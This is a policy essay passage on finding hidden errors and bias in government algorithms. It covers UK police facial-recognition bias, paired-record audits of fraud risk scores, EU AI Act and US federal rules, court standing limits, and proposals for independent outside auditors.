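A false match harms someone whom the police photographed after an earlier arrest, possibly years ago and possibly without a conviction, rather than the person in the CCTV image. Most wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the search image, so searches for Black women mainly put other Black women on the list.

The laboratory estimated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates at the top of the list. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those candidates.

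A trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match that the operator confirms. The procedure the Home Office describes does not include telling the people on the list. The operator will reject many of the wrong candidates, who will suffer no harm. Others may be investigated without any contact from the police, and those whom officers question may not learn that a face search was the reason.

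According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a wrongful arrest would be reported only if somebody traced it back to a search. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match.

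### What police chiefs and the Home Office knew

Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The department received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September.

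The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. DESIblitz reported that the council's lead for the database later defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

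The fall of three-quarters does not show how many true matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches. So either most of the lists that disappeared contained only wrong people, or true matches score much lower on real CCTV images than on the volunteers' photos. Only the second explanation would support the forces' complaint. The police could have found out which explanation was right by checking a random sample of the lost lists against cases in which they later identified the suspect by other means.

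Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published a version on 4 December, more than 20 months after it had seen the first findings. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the problem only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given how regularly the ICO met the Home Office and the police. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

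### What has happened in 2026

The Home Office's main safeguard is human review, which the laboratory did not test. At the government's request, the police inspectorate examined how officers use the searches and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *The Guardian*'s coverage, reports that some investigators had not known that a match is a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database can still be falsely matched.

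*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. It also reports that police did not always log their searches. The government had asked the inspectors to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, which is hard to trace without a log.

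A planted test could also cover the human reviewers. Testers would use the usual channels to submit photos of volunteers who are not in the database, and count how often an operator passes a wrong candidate to an investigator. The investigator would have to learn that the search was a test before approaching anyone.

The old software is due for replacement. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated it several times since. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test a new algorithm in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now says that forces can start using it in 2027, and describes it as "without bias".

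That is a stronger claim than the Home Office's 2025 statement that the new algorithm could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old algorithm could do that too, at least for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant, but the police chose not to stay at a high threshold. A small test can also find no significant difference when a real one exists. The threshold the police choose will partly determine whether the new algorithm treats people more equally, so they should publish it.

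### Testing a secret risk score with invented records

The same approach could detect false flags from a secret risk score, such as one for benefit fraud. Researchers have long tested employers by sending out pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An auditor could create pairs of benefit claims that are honest by design and identical except for one trait, run them through the model, and compare the results. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ only in nationality. (These figures are invented.)

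| | UK version flagged | UK version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK version flagged | 40 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Non-UK version not flagged | 10 pairs | 920 pairs |

Every claim is honest, so every flag is false. The model flags 7% of the non-UK versions and 5% of the UK ones. The evidence of unequal treatment is the 40 pairs in which only one version was flagged, which was the non-UK version in 30 of them. If the software always gives identical records the same score, even one such pair proves that nationality affects the result. If human reviewers take part, some pairs will differ by chance, but if nationality made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

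Invented people are difficult to hide from a fraud model, because it should flag a person with no past. The auditor could instead copy real records that investigators have already confirmed as honest, change one trait, and run the altered copies through a duplicate of the model. This also avoids sending false claims to a benefits office, which could be a crime without permission. But outsiders could not run this test without the agency's cooperation.

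Nor would the test reveal how often the model wrongly flags real people. That depends on how common each kind of claim is:

overall false-flag rate = sum over all kinds of honest claim of (share of honest claims of that kind × chance that the model flags that kind)

Planted cases can show how often a model wrongly flags each kind of claim, but not how common each kind is. Suppose the model flags 30% of honest claims from people who have just moved house and 1% of all other honest claims. If 2% of honest claimants have just moved, the model flags 1.6% of honest claims overall, but if 20% have, it flags 6.8%. The auditor would also miss any kind of claim they did not think to invent. A random sample of real cases avoids both problems.

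More seriously, changing one trait can prove that the trait affects the score, but it cannot reveal indirect discrimination. If nationality is not an input to Britain's model for benefit advances, as the department says, two records that differ only in nationality will always get the same score. The model would pass the test even though it flags real non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. An auditor could also change details that vary with nationality, such as work history or length of time at an address, but then some of the difference in scores might reflect a real difference in risk.

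### Who sets the test, sees the result and has to act

Whoever chooses the cases decides which errors a test can find. Airport staff who test their own colleagues may be easy to recognise, and their managers benefit from a good score. The National Physical Laboratory was independent enough to publish results that embarrassed its client, the Home Office, but the Home Office had commissioned a test of only the algorithm, on an existing set of mostly good photos. Critics of the police would probably have asked for a test that included blurred CCTV images and human operators.

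Keeping airport results secret is easier to justify than withholding false-match rates or a fraud model's fairness results, because an attacker could use a list of weaknesses at checkpoints. But the people who have to fix a problem need to know about it, even if the public does not.

In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from the inspector general's latest red-team tests to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, repeatedly asked the department to lift the restriction. He issued the report on 1 November. TSA had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but it had not replied by late March 2026. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had told Congress that all the recommendations had been carried out, but Cuffari wrote that his office had received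 no evidence of this.

The police chiefs had the laboratory's results and acted on them for a month. When they changed their minds, nobody outside policing and the Home Office could object. Publishing the old and new thresholds, with the reasons for the reversal, would have let others challenge the decision at the time.

The government plans a new oversight body that could seek a court order to stop a force from using such technology. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked whether the body would have enough resources and expertise, and what its oversight would mean in practice. That oversight should include early access to test results. A planted test produces no injured person with a reason to sue, so if an authority ignores the result, someone else who has seen it has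 to press for action. The data protection regulator could have done so, but it learned of the bias 14 months after the police chiefs did.

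## Laws that require checks without a complaint

US states check random samples of refused unemployment claims because federal rules require it. Few other authorities have to look for errors that nobody complains about. Newer AI rules in the European Union and the United States impose similar duties but exempt many of the systems that people are least able to complain about. The EU has also postponed most of its duties until at least December 2027.

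### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, that police use to profile suspects or assess someone's risk of offending, and that migration authorities use to assess travellers or examine asylum and visa applications. It is less clear whether a model like Sweden's, which only picks claims for investigation, is high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, tools for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement, so the Dutch tax authority's selection tools may fall outside the high-risk category. Software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so Robodebt would probably have been exempt.

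Most of the checking falls to the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, and to the organisation that uses it. An agency that builds its own fraud model is both. For most of these systems, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

An organisation that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them so. A sentence on every application form might be enough, but claimants would then learn only that a model scores everyone, not that it flagged them. People can also request an explanation of AI's part in a decision that seriously affects them, but if investigators question a parent for weeks and then clear them, the parent may never have received such a decision. For police systems, the duty to tell people follows the EU's 2016 directive on police data, under which national law can let police delay or withhold the information to protect an investigation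 or public security.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, and public authorities that use them, must register the systems in an EU database. The public can see the entries for benefits systems. Only the European Commission and certain national regulators can see those for police, migration and border systems, which also omit the description of a system's inputs and logic. A journalist could therefore use the database to discover a benefits model but not a police one.

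Providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its use, though police need not hand over sensitive operational data. The Act does not specify which cases to check, so a provider could look only at people the system flagged and never find anyone it missed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. That guidance could recommend checking random samples.

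Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, usually within 15 days. But the 15 days begin when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a discriminatory model goes unreported if nobody has tested it.

Equality bodies and other national authorities that protect fundamental rights have the most useful power for finding hidden failures. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires without waiting for a complaint. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a system discriminates, they can request a technical test of it. The original Act let them request documents directly from the provider or user. Under the July amendments, they apply to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which must respond "without undue delay". They keep any powers they have under other laws. However,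 they are not obliged to use these powers. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman already had the power to inspect the benefit fraud model without a complaint and chose not to.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If an intelligence service used a model to propose names for a watchlist, only national law would determine whether anyone outside the service had to check it. The Act would apply if police used the same model to investigate ordinary crime.

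### What applies in December 2026

The July amendments postponed three sections of the Act for the systems described above. Those sections define which systems are high-risk and set out most of the duties of providers and users.

| Duty | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet requirements on accuracy, data and record-keeping | Provider | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people about the system and monitor its use | Organisation using it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
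| Assess effects on fundamental rights before use | Mainly public authorities | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Register the system, analyse its performance and report serious incidents | Provider | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| Explain a decision on request | Organisation using it | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| Give rights bodies access to documents | Market surveillance authority | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |

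The provisions in the last three rows have little effect yet because they concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027.

For systems already in use by then, private organisations need to comply only if they significantly change the system's design, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A benefits office that starts using a model in November 2027 would therefore have almost three years to comply, while one that starts using a new model in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

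The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A provider cannot easily show that a model is accurate enough without an agreed way to measure accuracy. But agencies do not need a European standard to check a random sample of their own decisions.

The main new duties from August 2026 concern transparency, such as telling users about certain AI systems and marking AI-generated content, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note. These duties do not help someone with a secret risk score. The Act's ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality has applied since February 2025.

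One of the July amendments could help agencies that said they were unsure whether they could study ethnic origin. It lets providers and users process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The amendment does not require users of high-risk systems to test for bias.

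Until the postponed duties apply, data protection authorities do much of this checking under older laws. They can open an inspection without a complaint. Sweden's authority did so, and closed the case after the agency withdrew the model.

### Having a regulator check a police file

If police restrict someone's access to their own file, the 2016 police data directive lets that person have the data protection authority check it for them, which is known as indirect access. The authority can look for data that police hold unlawfully, have kept too long or have attached to the wrong person. It must then tell the person at least that it has carried out the necessary checks and that they can go to court. It does not have to say whether a file exists or whether the police corrected anything.

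A Belgian case shows how little such checks can tell the person affected. In 2016 the country's security authority refused clearance to a man who wanted to help set up an event in Brussels, because he had attended ten demonstrations. When he later asked for access to the police data about him, the supervisory body replied only that it had carried out the necessary checks. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a reply is a decision the person can challenge in court, and that the supervisory body may have to disclose more when confidentiality allows.

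Indirect access can find many errors. In 2008 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, checked entries on suspects in a national police database for people who had requested it, and found that only 17% of the entries were accurate. As with successful Medicare appeals, this figure does not describe cases that nobody asked about, and the procedure helps only people who suspect they have a file.

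### What US federal agencies must do

For US federal agencies, the main rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Uses presumed to be high-impact include identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors and detecting benefit fraud.

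A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so an agency could not use the Swedish benefits agency's defence. The memorandum also says that AI can cause harm when nobody can tell that a decision was made, such as when a program running in the background "silently declines to take an action".

Agencies must do the following:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions
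- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not work on the system reviews
- monitor the system in use, including for violations of civil rights
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The agency must therefore look for errors itself, and even the independent reviewer works for the agency. The minimum practices do not include checking a random sample of results, or Engstrom and Ho's proposal to reserve random cases for staff to decide.

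According to a coalition letter from the ACLU (2025), the new memorandum kept appeals but dropped the previous version's requirement that agencies tell people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits.

The memorandum would not have covered several systems that failed. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows human-written rules, such as Michigan's MiDAS, and it applies only to federal agencies, while states run unemployment insurance. It also creates no rights for the public, so an affected person cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

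### Waivers and compliance in 2026

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after concluding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

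Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two high-impact uses.

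Hardly any agency had used a waiver. FedScoop found one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review. Reclassifying a system was an easier way to avoid the checks, and the agency that has to carry them out also decides whether they apply. The Energy Department changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since neither tool is obviously used to decide anything about individuals.

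More worryingly, Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, the departments with the most sensitive systems, were among those that had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets its agents photograph people and identify them by face recognition. The department may have done the tests, but outsiders could not tell without an updated inventory.

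### The exemption for national security

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or military command. Intelligence agencies also do not have to follow the minimum practices for their other systems, though the budget office encourages them to.

A separate Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25, covered AI in national security until June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11. NSM-25's accompanying framework had banned some uses and set safeguards for others, including AI that classifies someone as a suspected terrorist. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". NSPM-11 requires an annual review of key guidance and an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

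NSPM-11 still requires agencies to use AI consistently with constitutional rights and privacy law. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to do this. Older policies remain relevant, including ethics principles for the intelligence agencies, but those principles do not require anyone to measure how many people a system wrongly flags. Inspectors general and congressional committees can still investigate, as can the federal oversight board, which is down to one member.

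### Why courts seldom fill the gap

US federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Someone named in a secret file will often struggle to meet it, even if the file is wrong.

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his name was on a "terrorist list". TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had put an alert in his file. Its software used a fixed rule to compare people's first and last names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. It did not check dates of birth, so it flagged people who merely shared a name with someone on the list.

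Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. Over the seven months the lawsuit covered, TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could seek damages for TransUnion's failure to take reasonable care over accuracy. TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 people's alerts to anyone in that period, and the majority compared those alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

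The Court also rejected the argument that these people had faced a risk of future harm, partly because there was no evidence they had known about the alerts, so they could not have suffered from worrying about them. Secrecy therefore makes people less likely to claim damages and weakens any claim they do bring.

The majority had a sensible reason for its position. If people could claim damages for every database error, even one that was never used, companies could owe large sums for errors that had hurt nobody, and courts would be doing the work of regulators. The ruling also left people able to seek court orders to prevent imminent and substantial harm. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the law gave each consumer a personal right to a carefully prepared file, and that violating this right should be enough to sue.

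An alert can sit unused for years before a business requests the file, which makes detection harder. A lawsuit over the unused alerts might have led to corrections before anyone was refused a car or a flat. Ramirez discovered his alert because a dealer happened to tell him why it had refused him.

Secret government programmes raise the same problem. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a US surveillance law. The Supreme Court ruled that they had no right to sue because they could not show that the government, which kept its targets secret, was intercepting their communications.

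### The case for outside auditors

If affected people cannot sue and agencies mostly check themselves, someone else has to check for failures. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare proposals for AI audits with existing audits of company accounts, factories, nursing homes and other subjects. They argue that an audit achieves little unless the auditor is independent, has access to the system, is protected from retaliation, and can count on someone to act on the results.

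The evidence is strongest on auditors' independence. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the factories they inspected did. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the work.

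They consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI audits. The recruitment software company HireVue commissioned an audit that covered documents about only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Outsiders who audit without permission face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it targeted adverts, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed campaigners.

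Raji and colleagues propose a national register of audit results to make audits harder to ignore. The results would be available, at least in summary, to the public or to approved applicants, and regulators could use them to decide where to act. Raji and colleagues also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, to help choose what to audit. They recognise that complaints are an uneven guide to harm, since residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets.

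By these standards, the reviewer required by M-25-21 and a provider that certifies its own system under the AI Act are both internal auditors. Europe's equality bodies are closer to external auditors because they are independent and can obtain documents, though only through another regulator.

Much of the evidence comes from other fields, and Raji and colleagues note that the conditions may depend on one another. For example, access may help only if the auditor is also independent. The audits they studied mostly concern companies, whose main worry is trade secrets, but auditing watchlists and fraud models raises harder problems.

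### Protecting secrets and privacy during an audit

The strongest objection to outside audits is that every additional person who sees a system could leak it. Agencies often argue that a leak could help suspects and fraudsters, but it could also hurt the people the audit is meant to protect. Benefit files contain details of people's health and families, and the claimants never agreed to let an auditor read them.

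EU lawmakers allowed the use of sensitive data for bias tests. One condition in the July amendments is that no other party may receive or access the data. This protects privacy, but it may prevent an independent auditor from repeating an agency's test on the same data.

Raji and colleagues reply that all the audit systems they studied give auditors access to confidential information, and that this access need not be direct. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software without requiring companies to hand over their models. An agency could also run an auditor's test on its own computers and return only the totals, much as Treasury economists did in the study of US tax audits. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the agency had run the right test on complete data.

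Another approach is to let the auditor see everything but limit what becomes public. The US board that inspects accounting firms keeps certain defects confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly. This approach would suit weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as those at airport checkpoints. It would work less well for false accusations, because the people affected would not learn what had happened to them.

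For the most secret systems, governments can use inspectors with security clearance. Under the AI Act, when police or migration authorities develop their own high-risk systems, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only the regulator's cleared staff may read them. This rule, too, will matter only once the duties for high-risk systems apply.

Britain already has security-cleared inspectors for surveillance. They work for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, and inspect the records of intelligence agencies and police forces. If the commissioner learns of an error that has caused someone significant harm, and decides that telling the person is in the public interest, the law requires the commissioner to tell them about the error and their right to go to a tribunal, even if they never suspected anything. Under the public-interest test, the commissioner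 can still stay silent if disclosure would damage an investigation.

An arrangement like this could work for watchlists and fraud models, but the inspectors would need enough time and staff to check random cases as well as the errors that agencies report. They would also have to look beyond the agency's records. An inspector with security clearance who cannot speak to the person in the file may never learn that an informant confused that person with a cousin, though travel or employment records from elsewhere might reveal it.
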